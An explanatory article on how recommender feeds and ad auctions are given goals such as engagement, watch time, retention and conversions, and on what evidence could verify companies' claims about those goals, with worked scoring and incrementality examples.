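# How recommender and ad-targeting systems are given goals, and whether those goals can be verified

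## How a feed or an ad system is given a goal

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a collection too large to browse and ranks them. Social feeds, video sites, streaming services and online shops all use one, and the systems that choose which advertisements a person sees work in much the same way. GroupLens, one of the earliest recommender systems, dates from the mid-1990s. Its users rated posts on Usenet, then the main discussion forum on the internet, with a single keystroke, and the software predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Getting people to rate everything they read proved difficult. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's record of a 2020 workshop, describes how designers turned to things people already did, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. Such recorded behaviour, which also includes likes, replies, shares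 and time spent, is usually called engagement.

Several parties have a stake in what a feed or ad system shows. *Value and Impact of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2022) gives the example of a hotel-booking site. The traveller wants the hotel that suits her best. The site earns most from the hotels that pay the highest commission, while a hotel chain may want to fill whichever property has empty rooms that month. Whoever designs the ranking decides, openly or by default, how much each interest counts. That decision sets the system's objective, or goal, which is whatever its makers build or tune it to increase.

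Few of the goals that a company would name in public can guide a ranking directly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains why in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A platform may care about revenue, users who are happy enough to return, and perhaps civic life, but it has no good way to tell how showing one post to one person at one moment affects any of these. Engagement gives feedback on every post, so platforms use it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly.

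### The ranking pipeline

A large platform has too many items to examine each one whenever someone opens the app, so it selects them in stages. X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes how X builds its main feed. The first stage, candidate retrieval, gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts that match a model of the user's interests. Retrieval can be quick and crude because it only has to produce a plausible shortlist, but a post it misses cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored later.

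The software then attaches information to each candidate, such as its predicted topic or its author's verification status, and a model predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions on it. These models learn from logs of past behaviour. In Narayanan's simplified account, the model predicts that a user will respond to a post as people with similar tastes responded to similar posts. The models can be very large. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes a ranker at the image-sharing site Pinterest with 1.37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that predicts 15 kinds of engagement. Even so, they are bad at predicting what any one person will do next. On most platforms people engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them, and the predictions are useful in aggregate, over very large numbers of people and posts.

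A scoring formula combines the predictions for each post into a single number, and the system ranks the posts by that number. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged for safety. A final step mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and other modules. Platforms also tend to spread out posts by the same author at this point, since ranking by score alone would let one favourite author fill the screen. An advertising system works similarly, except that an auction combines the predictions with advertisers' bids for a click or a conversion (a purchase, sign-up or app installation).

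### How weights decide the order

Most scoring formulas are weighted sums. The score is the total of *w* × *p* over all the actions in the formula, where *p* is the predicted probability of an action and *w* is the weight the platform gives it. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that *p* and *w* differ in kind. Each *p* is a forecast, which can be checked against data, while each *w* is the platform's judgment of what an action is worth.

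Suppose a platform has two posts to rank and gives a like a weight of 1, a reply a weight of 10, and a report to the moderators a weight of −50.

| | Like | Reply | Report | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.64 | −0.08 |

Post A scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. Post B, which draws fewer likes but four times as many replies and reports, scores 0.04 + 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.64 and ranks first. If the platform cuts the reply weight from 10 to 1, A scores 0.07 and B scores −0.08, so the order reverses. The posts tie at a reply weight of 3.5. Only the reply weight has changed; the posts, the reader and the predictive model are the same. The penalty for reports has surprisingly little effect here. With the reply weight at 10, the platform would have to raise that penalty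 from 50 to more than 180 before A overtook B.

A weighted sum also lets one kind of engagement substitute for another. At the original weights, one expected reply counts as much as ten expected likes, so a post with no expected replies can still rank high if it has enough expected likes. Li and Gao argue that this favors posts linking to low-credibility sites, because those posts draw more of their engagement from quick reactions. They simulated X's ranking, calibrated the simulation on posts from the 2024 US election, and found that changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. A rule that held back a post's score until the model predicted enough replies and quotes closed much of the gap. The evidence comes from a simulation, not X's live system, but it is a reason to examine how a formula combines its predictions as well as the weights it gives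 them.

Online shops can use other kinds of formula. The *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a preliminary ranking stage for online shopping that multiplies its inputs, with default weights of 1.5 on predicted clicks, 0.75 on predicted conversions and 0 on price, so a higher price does not raise an item's score at this stage. Production formulas are also much longer than the two-post example. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms and adjustments.

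### Three places where a goal can sit

A goal is most visible in the scoring formula, but the model that supplies the formula's predictions has already been trained toward a target. Most rankers are trained to predict accurately whether a logged user clicked, liked or replied. The choice of what to predict is less neutral than this target looks, because the formula can reward only the actions or survey answers that the model predicts. In some systems, the training target includes more of the goal. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes the ranker on YouTube's watch page as a reinforcement-learning model, which learns to increase a reward, so whoever defines that reward sets a goal directly in training.

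Platforms use a launch metric to decide whether to keep a change to the system. Engineers constantly propose changes, and platforms evaluate them with randomised tests called A/B tests. The platform randomly assigns users to the current system or the altered one, then compares the metric's average in each group. Because the groups initially differ only by chance, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the change. These tests typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

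Companies' papers show which metrics they use to judge success. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports 2.10% more time spent and 3.52% more likes, comments and shares. *DRanker* (Khokher, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of over 1% in a "key engagement metric" on the Disney+ homepage and 0.5% more daily active users. Companies also judge the retrieval stage by such metrics. For TikTok's test of a new source of candidates for specialised topics, the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) reports a rise of about 4.1% in engagement with those topics and 0.0111% in engagement overall, an increase that only a very large test could detect.

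Launch decisions steer a system even when the launch metric appears in none of its formulas. If a company keeps only the changes that raise time spent, then after several hundred tests its system will be good at raising time spent, whatever the engineers intended. AI agents have made this selection faster. *AgentX* (2026) describes a three-week trial at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, in which three automated workers took 374 ideas through proposal, coding and testing. Ten proved fit to launch, and the eight that concerned the main feed raised time in the app by a combined 0.561%. People still reviewed the ideas, but the launch metric was now used to select from several times as many candidates.

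Selection of this kind can also accumulate error. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a "KEEP ratchet" at the Chinese games company NetEase. When an automated system accepts a change because of a lucky measurement in an offline trial, the altered model becomes the baseline for later trials. A run of such acceptances looks like steady progress but may be mostly noise.

Companies limit the launch metric with guardrails, which are measures that a change must not damage. Kuaishou sets separate guardrails for each line of business, but it also weighs several business objectives together in a composite score. A change that moderately worsens a guardrail can go to an exception review and still launch if its benefit is large enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe two levels of objective above these launch decisions: team goals, which companies check over six to twelve months against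 a group of users who never received the new features, and company-wide targets such as revenue or daily active users. Both affect the feed mainly through the launch metrics that managers choose to serve them.

### When the three disagree

A ranking change at Kuaishou shows how a goal can differ between the places where it is specified. The aim was to increase watch time in the main feed. One of the AI agents proposed adding a term for "post-consumption value", a signal built from what people do after a video, such as sharing, saving or replaying it. The hypothesis was that these actions indicate lasting worth that the existing score underused. The first version multiplied a relevance-based score by (1 + *βP*), where *P* is the new signal and *β* is a fixed weight.

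In the randomised test, watch time rose by 0.021%, too little to be reliable, and the number of active devices fell by 0.023%. The diagnosis was that bait-like videos also attract shares and replays. A second version ignored the signal below a threshold, weighted it according to how active the user was, and replaced the underlying relevance-based score with one aimed at viewing duration. Watch time rose by 0.071%, and *AgentX* reports the change as a success.

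That feed has several goals at once. Its predictive models are built to forecast behaviour accurately. Its formula rewards a blend that includes signs of lasting value, and a company could truthfully say so in public. But the lasting-value term had to increase minutes watched to be kept, and when it did not, the engineers' agents rebuilt the formula around duration. Of these goals, the launch metric, minutes watched, is probably the best guide to what the feed will look like in two years, because it determines which formulas are kept.

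Engineers screen ideas on logged data before testing them live, but a better offline score may not mean a better result with users. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) presents a procedure for checking this link case by case. The procedure trains one model that can run at different trade-offs between two objectives, serves each setting to a random share of live traffic, and uses regression to check which offline measures moved with the business results.

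### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Every quantity in these three places is a proxy, and under Goodhart's law a measure used as a target stops measuring well. The early news recommenders took a click on a headline as a sign that the article was valuable to the reader, which was a fair assumption while nobody was writing headlines for the algorithm. Once clicks decided what people saw, the ranking favoured items that people were more likely to click than to read, and publishers learned to supply them. Partnership on AI describes clickbait as entirely a matter of the difference between user value and user clicks. YouTube ranked by click rate until 2012, when sexualised and misleading thumbnails had become so common that it changed to expected watch time. Expected watch time is also a proxy, but it is harder to inflate with a thumbnail.

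Economists distinguish revealed preference, what a person's behaviour suggests she wants, from stated preference, what she says she wants when asked. Engagement is a proxy based on revealed preference. The two often agree, but a reader may reply to a post because it made her angry or watch a video she would rather have skipped. The study *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking selected for them.

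The length of a test also introduces a proxy, because results from two weeks have to stand in for results over years. Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which the result changed over time. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook removed many of the quality terms, including the one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active. A company that relied only on the early figures would have left the trashy videos' ranking alone and removed the quality terms, even if its only goal was for people to come back.

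### Four claims to verify

Companies often say that their systems serve users or society as well as company revenue. Such a benign-goal claim can mean at least four things, each of which requires different evidence. For example, the platform with posts A and B might announce that its feed now favours good conversation.

Saying that a feed's goal is conversation may mean that the company has adopted that goal. Internal documents could support this, as could the scoring formula, which gives replies a weight of 10. But the weight would show only that the company adopted the goal for the formula. If the company still accepts or rejects changes to the feed based on time spent, it has adopted conversation as the goal for scoring and a different goal for choosing changes.

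Verifying a goal may mean confirming that the deployed system pursues it. A document or a code release cannot establish that by itself because, as Bekavac and Mayer note, outsiders cannot confirm that the disclosed code is the code that runs. The weights are even harder to check. Narayanan observed in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the code Twitter released in 2023 did not include the engagement formula, whose weights the company adjusts often, stores separately and had to publish on their own.

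A company can be candid on both counts and still have a bad measure. Whether replies indicate good conversation is a question of validity, the social scientists' term for how well a measure captures the concept it stands for. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) studied a question of this type using data from millions of Twitter users. They treated a tweet's value to a reader as a hidden variable and used the "See less often" button as a strong signal of it, assuming that people do not value the tweets on which they press it. They then estimated the probability that a reader values a tweet given everything else she did with it. Retweets were stronger evidence of value than replies, and replies were stronger evidence than clicks. Milli and colleagues chose not to judge the method by whether engagement rose, because that would assume that engagement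 and value are equivalent, which they doubted. However, their estimate depends on the button, which a reader may never press even if she regrets an hour of scrolling.

Finally, the claim may be that the feed has good effects, such as making its users argue less bitterly or feel better. Neither code nor weights can show this. Twitter's release revealed that the formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against reading that as two to four times the audience, because reach depends on how users respond and how their responses then change the ranking. Measuring an effect requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and usually only the platform can run one. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom shift satisfaction, wellbeing or polarization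 by enough for a typical experiment to detect. So a company that tested its conversation feed for two weeks and found no harm to wellbeing would have learned very little about whether there was any.

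## The case for engagement as the goal

The first argument for ranking by engagement is that the data is plentiful. Ordinary use gives a ranker billions of examples to learn from. Even people who never like, rate or comment on anything provide data when they scroll, pause and leave. Surveys provide far less. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms survey only a small fraction of users, about a small fraction of posts.

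Behaviour also takes effort to fake. Anyone can say that they love documentaries, but watching one takes an hour. Software can generate fake views, however. According to *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022), YouTube deleted 2 billion views from record companies' channels in December 2012, and it publishes no data from which outsiders could tell how common fake views are. Faking weeks of return visits from an account that otherwise behaves like a person is much harder than faking a single click, so this part of the argument is stronger for measures that cover a longer period.

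Defenders also say that engagement is less paternalistic than the alternatives. A company that ranked posts by its own idea of what is worthwhile would be deciding for a billion people how to spend an evening, whereas ranking by behaviour leaves that decision to each of them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defended the premise behind such ranking under oath in February 2026, in a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram had addicted a young user. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he called it a "basic assumption" that people will use a valuable thing more. Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, argued in a September 2026 interview covered by PPC Land that another viewer's dislike of a video should not stop him from seeing it.

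The anti-paternalist argument supports engagement over a company's own rubric, but not over surveys, because asking users what they want also defers to them. The case for engagement over surveys has to rest on its practical advantages. Platforms also don't defer to their users completely. Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's recommendation system, wrote in a 2021 post for YouTube that some viewers might report being very satisfied with flat-earth videos, and that the company still did not want to recommend them.

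Misleading headlines may raise clicks this week, but readers who feel cheated will open the app less often next month, so a company that wants them to keep coming back for years has a reason not to mislead them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Los Angeles court that decisions which profit the company at the expense of people's wellbeing are bad for it in the long run. This argument supports retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, much more than it supports clicks as the goal.

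### What the measures record

A click records a person's response to a headline or thumbnail, before they have seen the item itself. Dwell time, the number of seconds an item stays open or on the screen, reflects their response to the item and covers people who never click anything. Very short dwell times are informative. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest users who opened an image for less than a second were much less likely to save anything afterward and more likely to leave. Long dwell times are harder to interpret, because people also linger over confusing charts and car crashes, or put the phone down. Watch time, the equivalent for video, has the same problem and also depends on the video's length.

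Measures of active days don't count how long people use an app. *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems* (2023) describes two that are common in the industry, LT7 and LT30, which count the days on which a person uses an app within a window of seven or thirty days. Someone who checks an app for thirty seconds on four days of the week has an LT7 of 4, and so does someone who uses it for four whole evenings. A company can't raise this measure by lengthening sessions, though it may raise it by sending more notifications. The paper's rule for launch decisions makes retention the goal. If LT rises and the number of daily users at least holds steady, a fall in any other metric is acceptable.

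Frequent use can predict retention without showing what brings people back. *Engagement is an antimetric*, an essay critical of engagement as a proxy, quotes Google's account of how it measured engagement with Gmail. The team tracked the share of active users who visited on five or more days in the past week, and found that this share strongly predicted longer-term retention. But people open their email every day largely because other people write to them, and they would do so even if the email program were mediocre.

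### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

When Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations at YouTube in early 2011, his team was using machine learning to maximise clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) illustrates the problem with a viewer searching for footage of a fight. She would click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. She would then try another video, and another, and the system counted each click as a success even though she hadn't found the footage.

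On 15 March 2012 YouTube changed its algorithm to favour watch time, and daily views fell by about 20%. Two hypothetical videos, each shown 1,000 times, illustrate the difference between favouring views and favouring watch time.

| | Clicks | Average minutes watched per click | Total minutes | Minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man describing the fight | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.05 |
| Footage of the fight | 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.20 |

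The man in his living room gets more clicks than the footage but less watch time. To rank new videos by watch time, a system needs to predict minutes watched per showing. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) describes how YouTube later did this with weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which are clicks divided by showings without a click. The weighted version weights each click by the minutes watched and counts each showing without a click once. The odds become 200 ÷ 960, or 0.21, for the footage and 50 ÷ 900, or 0.06, for the man talking. Both are close to the minutes watched per showing, and the approximation is good as long as most showings do not lead to a click.

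The change removed the reward for misleading thumbnails. One creator phoned Goodrow to say he had quit his job to make such videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. But creators also began adjusting their videos to the new measure. By August 2012, when YouTube published a post explaining the policy, some were making their videos longer to collect more minutes, while others were shortening them so that viewers would watch a larger share. YouTube told both groups that this would not help in itself, because it credited a video with the whole viewing session it contributed to, including the videos watched afterwards. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reports that the company then extended the policy from suggested videos to search. Watch time also suited the business, since longer viewing leaves more room for advertisements.

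The public evidence that viewers benefited from YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time is weaker than the story suggests. Goodrow said that as many people visited the site as before and that watch time rose. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that the average view lasted 3.95 minutes after the change, up from 3.39 in January 2012 and 2.96 in March 2011. But the drop in abandoned views would have raised that average even if nobody had watched more. Softpedia also wrote that total time on the site had fallen, while YouTube said in its post that it had risen immediately, and only YouTube had the logs needed to check. Cunningham and colleagues say the change increased retention in the long run, but the 2021 post by Goodrow that they cite gives no figure for retention.

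In its 2012 post, YouTube treated more watching as a sign of happier viewers. It has since retreated from that view. Fortune (2019) reports that the company changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction" and was later tracking "quality watch time" alongside total time on the site. In his 2021 post, Goodrow mentioned nights when he stayed up watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In 2026, Beaupré described viewers who sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. He said YouTube's goal is long-term value, which it judges by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered.

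### Testing whether people come back

The best evidence that engagement ranking brings people back comes from long-running holdout groups, randomly chosen users whom a platform leaves on a different feed for months or years. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) says platforms rank by engagement because these experiments consistently show much higher long-run retention with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop attended by several companies that had kept such groups and seen the same result. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

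Cunningham and colleagues describe several limits of these comparisons. The ranked feeds used many terms besides predicted engagement, so the results can't be attributed to engagement alone. The chronological feeds usually had some quality filters. The experiments measured only the people reading the feeds, not the people posting or their friends. A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, since it doesn't try to pick out what a reader would like. The ranked feeds' better results show that selection helps, but leave open whether engagement is the best basis for selecting. The workshop participants generally believed that adding measures of quality raises retention further.

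Retention is hard to optimise directly, even if it is a company's real aim. Wang and colleagues explain that a return visit comes late, gives only one sparse signal, and could be due to any of the hundreds of items the person saw earlier. A successful service also has little room to improve retention, as *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022) notes of Netflix. Suppose that 98% of subscribers renew each month and a better ranking would raise this to 98.1%. By the usual statistical standards, a test would need about 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that tests hundreds of changes a year needs a faster measure.

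So companies look for surrogates, actions visible within a session or soon afterwards that predict whether people will return. Wang and colleagues searched for them among people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of this group went on to use it on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. The researchers built about a thousand candidate signals from what each person did on the day between the two periods, and trained a model to predict who would become a regular. Given one person who did and one who did not, the model correctly identified the regular 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

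Several familiar signals were misleading. Clicks, for example, seemed to predict that a person would return, but when the team adjusted for how many images each person had seen, more clicks went with a lower chance of returning. People who click a lot may just be browsing a lot. Saving images, and following one image to others like it, remained good signs. Pinterest now credits a recommendation with the actions that follow it, using the sum of *γ*<sup>*i*−1</sup>*r*<sub>*i*</sub> over the later steps of the session, where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the value of the action at step *i*, such as a save or a download, and *γ* is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the credit for later steps.

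A surrogate is useful only if changes that raise it also raise retention, and a correlation across users cannot establish that. Pinterest could probably increase saves by nagging people to save things, without making anyone more likely to return. The team also found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, by about two hours at the median, but keen users have longer sessions and return sooner anyway. Randomised tests can show whether raising a surrogate also raises retention, and Wang and colleagues report that their rewards improved both engagement and retention in such tests. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that a related surrogate, based on people going back to items they had saved, increased retention in an experiment on 24 million Pinterest users.

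### What Netflix's recommendations add

The most detailed public estimate of how much personalised recommendation adds to engagement comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses 35 days of viewing data from early 2025, covering about 2 million American subscribers who could choose from some 7,000 titles. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in the company, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

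Their difficulty was that Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably have watched them anyway. They modelled each person as choosing one title a day, or none, according to a utility with three parts: how well the title fits tastes inferred from her viewing history, a bonus if Netflix recommends it to her, and chance. To separate the bonus from taste, they used the random variation that Netflix builds into its recommendations so that it can learn. They then checked the model against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed more of one kind of title, such as films, at the expense of others. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

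The researchers used the model to simulate three simpler recommenders. One picked titles at random, and one showed everybody the same popular titles. The third used matrix factorisation, the standard approach in 2015, which infers tastes from a table of who watched what. Engagement here means the probability that a person watches anything on a given day.

| Replacement for the current system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
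|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Most engagement would remain even if recommendations were random, which is plausible for a service where people can search for titles and continue a series they have started. The matrix factorisation model was basic and untuned, so the 4% may overstate the current system's advantage. But Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because people would come to trust a worse recommender less.

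Defenders of engagement can also cite a second calculation. People to whom Netflix recommends a title are far more likely to watch it than average people to whom it does not. About 51% of that gap exists because they were already more likely to watch the title, and 42% because a recommendation has more effect on them than on people in general. Only 7% comes from the effect that recommending the title would have on anyone. The current system gets its results mainly by matching people to titles, and moderately popular titles benefit most.

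Inferring a benefit to viewers from these figures takes two more steps. Zielnicki and colleagues cite earlier research that engagement correlates with retention, and say that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare. But they decline to make precise claims about welfare, because recommendations might raise viewing in different ways, with different implications for the viewer. Their caution is justified because the model treats utility as whatever makes a choice more likely. A suggestion that saves someone a long search and one that gets her to watch at midnight when she meant to go to bed both count as a bonus. Netflix is also a favourable case for inferring welfare from retention, since its subscribers pay every month to stay, while users of a free feed never have to decide whether it is worth the money.

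### Why else people return

People may come back to a service for reasons other than its value to them. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists habit, compulsion and a lack of alternatives. Jannach and Zanker add the difficulty of switching and the presence of other users. Someone who dislikes her feed may stay because her friends and her children's football club post there. The recommender also gives her a reason to stay, because a rival would have to learn her tastes from scratch.

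Part of this objection does not apply to randomised tests. Both groups in a test have the same kinds of friends and the same rival apps, so these cannot explain why one group returns more often than the other. But users' ties to friends and their choice of rival apps can still make retention a weaker check on the company. If leaving means losing touch with the football club, a feed can get a good deal worse before anyone leaves, and a test may show no change in retention when users' experience has changed considerably. The check is weaker still if managers do not wait for the retention results. The Knight-Georgetown Institute observes that many companies tie their employees' performance reviews to engagement, and a retention effect that takes two years to appear, like the one Facebook found when it removed quality terms, will come too late to count in most of those reviews.

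Compulsion is harder to answer, because a ranking could itself cause it. The test will show higher retention whether a change to the feed makes it more useful or makes people check it compulsively. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) compares a platform to a party host who brings out more crisps because a guest has finished them, when the guest had hoped to stop. In Los Angeles the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked Zuckerberg whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg replied, "I'm not sure what to say to that," and said he did not think it applied.

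Defenders can say that most habits are harmless, and that outsiders who call other people's pastimes compulsive are being paternalistic, which engagement ranking avoids. This is a good reply when an adult says she enjoys her feed. It fails when someone says she wants to use the feed less and cannot, because deferring to her would mean helping her cut back. It is also weaker for children, whose choices adults override all the time.

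In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set Meta a goal of increasing time spent by 12% in the following year, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). He testified that the company had since dropped such goals in favour of usefulness. Lanier also produced later internal "milestones", reported by the Daily Journal, in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. To tell whether the milestones were forecasts or targets, one would need to see which changes Meta rejected because they lowered time spent.

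In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed its platforms to addict children. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that the deal ended a trial in Oakland before the jury could reach a verdict, so it does not establish that the states were right. Its terms nevertheless conflict with the idea that more use means more value, at least for children. Meta must put a hard cap on children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram and stop sending them push notifications during school hours. Both changes are likely to lower the metrics that an engagement goal is meant to raise.

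## Conversion as the goal of advertising

A feed's owner decides what the feed should increase, but in advertising the advertiser chooses the goal from a menu. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a developer guide updated in June 2026, lists options including ad impressions, link clicks, video views, app installations, conversions such as purchases, and the value of those purchases.

The goal an advertiser chooses determines who sees the ad. If an app maker chooses installations, Meta shows the ad to people it expects to install the app. If the app maker chooses reach, Meta shows it to as many different people as the budget will cover. Suppose Ana has a 3% chance of placing a $10 order and Ben has a 1% chance of placing a $100 order. A system that maximizes the number of purchases would pick Ana, but one that maximizes their total value would pick Ben, because his expected order is worth $1 and hers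 is worth 30 cents. The advertiser chooses separately what to pay for, so a shop can set purchases as its goal and still pay each time the ad is shown.

### The ad auction

Each time a person is due to see an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads aimed at her. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives Meta's formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

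The bid is what the advertiser would pay for the action it wants. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a given person will take that action. Instagram says the quality score reflects feedback such as how often people hide the ad, and that faults such as sensational language lower it.

| Ad | Bid per purchase | Estimated action rate | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
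| Mattress | $20 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Socks | $5 | 3% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The sock ad wins with a bid a quarter the size of the mattress company's. Without the quality scores, it would have lost with 0.15 to the mattress ad's 0.20. The mattress company would have to bid more than $23 to win. Facebook (2017) said in a guide for advertisers that it charged a winner only for the value it displaced from the losing advertisers. If that means the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, the sock company pays about $4 a purchase.

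Some ad auctions have no separate term for quality. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes a common score that multiplies the bid per click by the predicted click rate and by 1,000 to give the expected revenue from a thousand showings. In such an auction, the viewer's interests matter only insofar as they affect how likely she is to click.

Most advertisers give Meta a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf for each person. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Meta's models set all three numbers in the formula (the bid, the predicted action rate and the quality score), and the company does not report individual bids to the advertiser. A mattress company that keeps losing auctions therefore can't tell which of the three is too low.

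### Credit for a sale and its cause

Advertisers judge a campaign by the sales that the platform credits to it. Under the common last-click rule, the platform credits a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked, if the click came within a set period before the purchase, such as seven days. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes a similar last-touch rule and criticizes it for ignoring earlier ads that may have built the buyer's interest. A bigger problem is that ads can get credit for sales to people who would have bought the product without seeing any ad.

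Suppose a shop spends $10,000 on a campaign. The platform makes 100,000 randomly chosen people eligible for the ad, and they make 2,000 purchases. It withholds the ad from another 100,000, who make 1,800. If the platform credits the ad with every purchase in the eligible group, it can report a cost of $5 per purchase. But about 1,800 of those purchases would have happened anyway, so the ad caused about 200, at $50 each. Its incrementality, the share of conversions that would not have happened without it, is about 10%. If the shop makes $30 on each sale before advertising costs, the reported purchases imply a profit of $50,000, but the campaign lost about $4,000.

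Even this experiment gives only a rough estimate. Groups of this size can differ by chance, so the 95% confidence interval is about 80 to 320 extra purchases, or $31 to $125 in ad spending per extra purchase. Small advertisers often can't run a test large enough to tell a good campaign from a bad one.

TikTok found a gap of this kind in its own advertising for new users. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across several markets, paid ads were consistently credited with more new users than experiments showed they had brought in. The team used the experiments to correct the daily figures. After TikTok used the corrected figures to help adjust its budgets, the share of credited users whom the ads had not brought in fell by about 15 percentage points, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that the correction caused the fall.

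Credit can also understate an ad's effect, for example when someone sees an ad, never clicks it and buys a month later. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compared last-click figures with the results of 2,226 experiments on Meta. The last-click figures explained only 19% of the variation between campaigns in conversions caused per dollar. A model trained on past experiments explained 88%, or 72% for advertisers it had not seen before. Last-click figures were more useful for deciding simply whether a campaign had paid off, disagreeing with the experiment in 12% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% to 12% for the model.

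The distinction between credit and cause also affects who sees an ad. Suppose Carla has a 10% chance of buying some shoes if she sees the ad and a 9.5% chance if she doesn't, while Dev's chances are 2% and 0.5%. The ad raises Dev's chance by 1.5 percentage points, three times as much as it raises Carla's. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) describes how the industry at the time bid in proportion to the probability of a purchase, which would mean bidding five times as much for Carla as for Dev. Advertisers gave full credit for a purchase to whichever bidding firm had shown the last ad, so a firm that pursued Carla would look more effective than one that pursued Dev.

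The estimated action rate in Meta's formula is also a probability of acting, so a system that uses it to seek conversions targets likely buyers, whether or not the ad will change their minds. Platforms have begun to correct for this in their reports. Amazon uses Gordon and Zettelmeyer's method to adjust credit to match experiments, and Meta's Incremental Attribution product takes a similar approach.

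### How a lift test works

The experiment in the shop example is a lift test. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta runs one. Meta randomly assigns people to a test or control group and runs the auction the same way for both. If the campaign's ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Meta removes it just before display and shows the runner-up. Meta then compares all conversions in the two groups, whether or not they followed a click.

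The comparison includes everyone in each group, even people who were never in an auction the ad could win. This dilutes the measured effect but keeps the groups comparable. If the shop instead compared people who saw its ad with people who did not, it would be comparing likely buyers picked by the system with everyone else.

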